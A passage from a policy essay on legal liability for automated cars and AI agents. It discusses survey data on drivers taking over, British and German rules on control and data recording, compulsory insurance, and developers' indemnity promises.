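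When the car was going to sacrifice the driver by driving off a cliff, 88.2% of participants said they would take over, compared with 59.4% when it was going to hit the pedestrians. Among those who preferred the road the car had chosen, 77.4% would still take over to drive off the cliff themselves, but only 34.3% would take over to drive into the pedestrians.

Ju and Kim conclude that many drivers want to avoid responsibility when their own safety is guaranteed. That is a plausible reading of the last figure, because letting the car hit the pedestrians has the same result as steering into them, but the participants don't have to do the steering themselves. But they may have been avoiding guilt rather than liability. The surveys did not vary what the law would make the driver pay, and taking over could only change who was harmed, not prevent the harm.

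Survey participants did say who should be responsible when a conflict between the driver's judgment and the car's leads to an accident. Their answers did not significantly predict whether they would take over. When the car was about to hit the pedestrians, 57% of those who held the driver responsible would take over, compared with 62% of those who held the car responsible. The difference is consistent with the worry, but it is small enough to be due to chance. With 500 participants, the surveys could also have missed a moderate effect.

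Ju and Kim's participants could think for as long as they liked, but a driver in a real emergency would have little time to consider liability. The bigger risk may be that some owners hear that touching the wheel makes them liable and get into the habit of leaving it alone. A rule like Britain's removes that motive and has few drawbacks, which is a good reason to prefer it even without proof that drivers respond to being made liable for taking the wheel.

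### Who must keep the records?

Any rule that depends on who was in control requires reliable records. In Britain, a user who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time allowed by a transition demand had not run out. A few seconds could determine whether the user is guilty, and the car's data will usually be the only good evidence. If the company responsible for the car also controls that data, the user will have a harder time proving their case.

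German law requires highly automated cars to record the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the car asks the driver to take over, or the system has a fault. The data must normally be kept for six months, or three years after an accident. These records settle most disputes over who was driving a level 3 car. They help less with level 2 cars, where both sides agree that the system was on but disagree about whether the driver was paying attention.

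Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, asked Congress to make companies report every death and injury, whoever was at fault, and to collect data whenever the software had been active within the previous 30 seconds. Without the 30-second window, the statistics would omit systems that switch themselves off just before a collision.

Requiring companies to record data does little if they can lose it without penalty. In Benavides, Tesla faced sanctions only because an independent expert had recovered the missing crash data. The EU's presumption of defect is a better incentive to keep records, because a company that fails to produce evidence the court has ordered may lose the case. But even complete records of a drive contain nothing about why engineers chose a particular timer.

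### Insurance and promises to pay

Compulsory insurance ensures that victims are paid, but it can weaken everyone's reason to take care. Under a British law of 2018, when a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates anyone hurt, including the user, and can then claim from the manufacturer. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) notes that the insurer's liability can be limited when the owner is at fault. For example, an owner who fails to install an essential software update may lose their cover. Owners therefore still have a reason to maintain the car, but whether manufacturers have a reason to improve it depends on whether insurers claim from them.

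Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, propose that the law identify a single responsible party in advance. Victims would then know whom to claim from, without a dispute over who or what was driving. But if that party can't recover anything from the others involved, those others have little legal reason to prevent harm. The European Parliament proposed a related rule in 2020 that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance, but the Commission did not turn it into a bill. No general rule requires insurance for AI agents, so neither the user nor a small developer may be able to pay a victim.

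Developers can also accept liability voluntarily. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Newly Possible's *Model State Automated Driving Law*, a draft for American states, would require such a commitment as a condition of registration, with the company warranting that the car's automated operation was reasonably safe. Koopman told Congress that one carmaker was telling customers they could play video games in its forthcoming car, but would not commit to being responsible if it crashed while they were playing.

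A developer that promises to indemnify a user agrees to reimburse damages the user has to pay. The victim can still sue the user, and the user can still go to prison. An unconditional promise removes the user's financial reason to be attentive. A promise that excludes careless users works much like manufacturer residual liability, except that the developer defines carelessness. If the terms cover only users who reviewed every one of an agent's several hundred approval requests, hardly anyone will qualify, and the promise gives the developer no added reason to send fewer requests.
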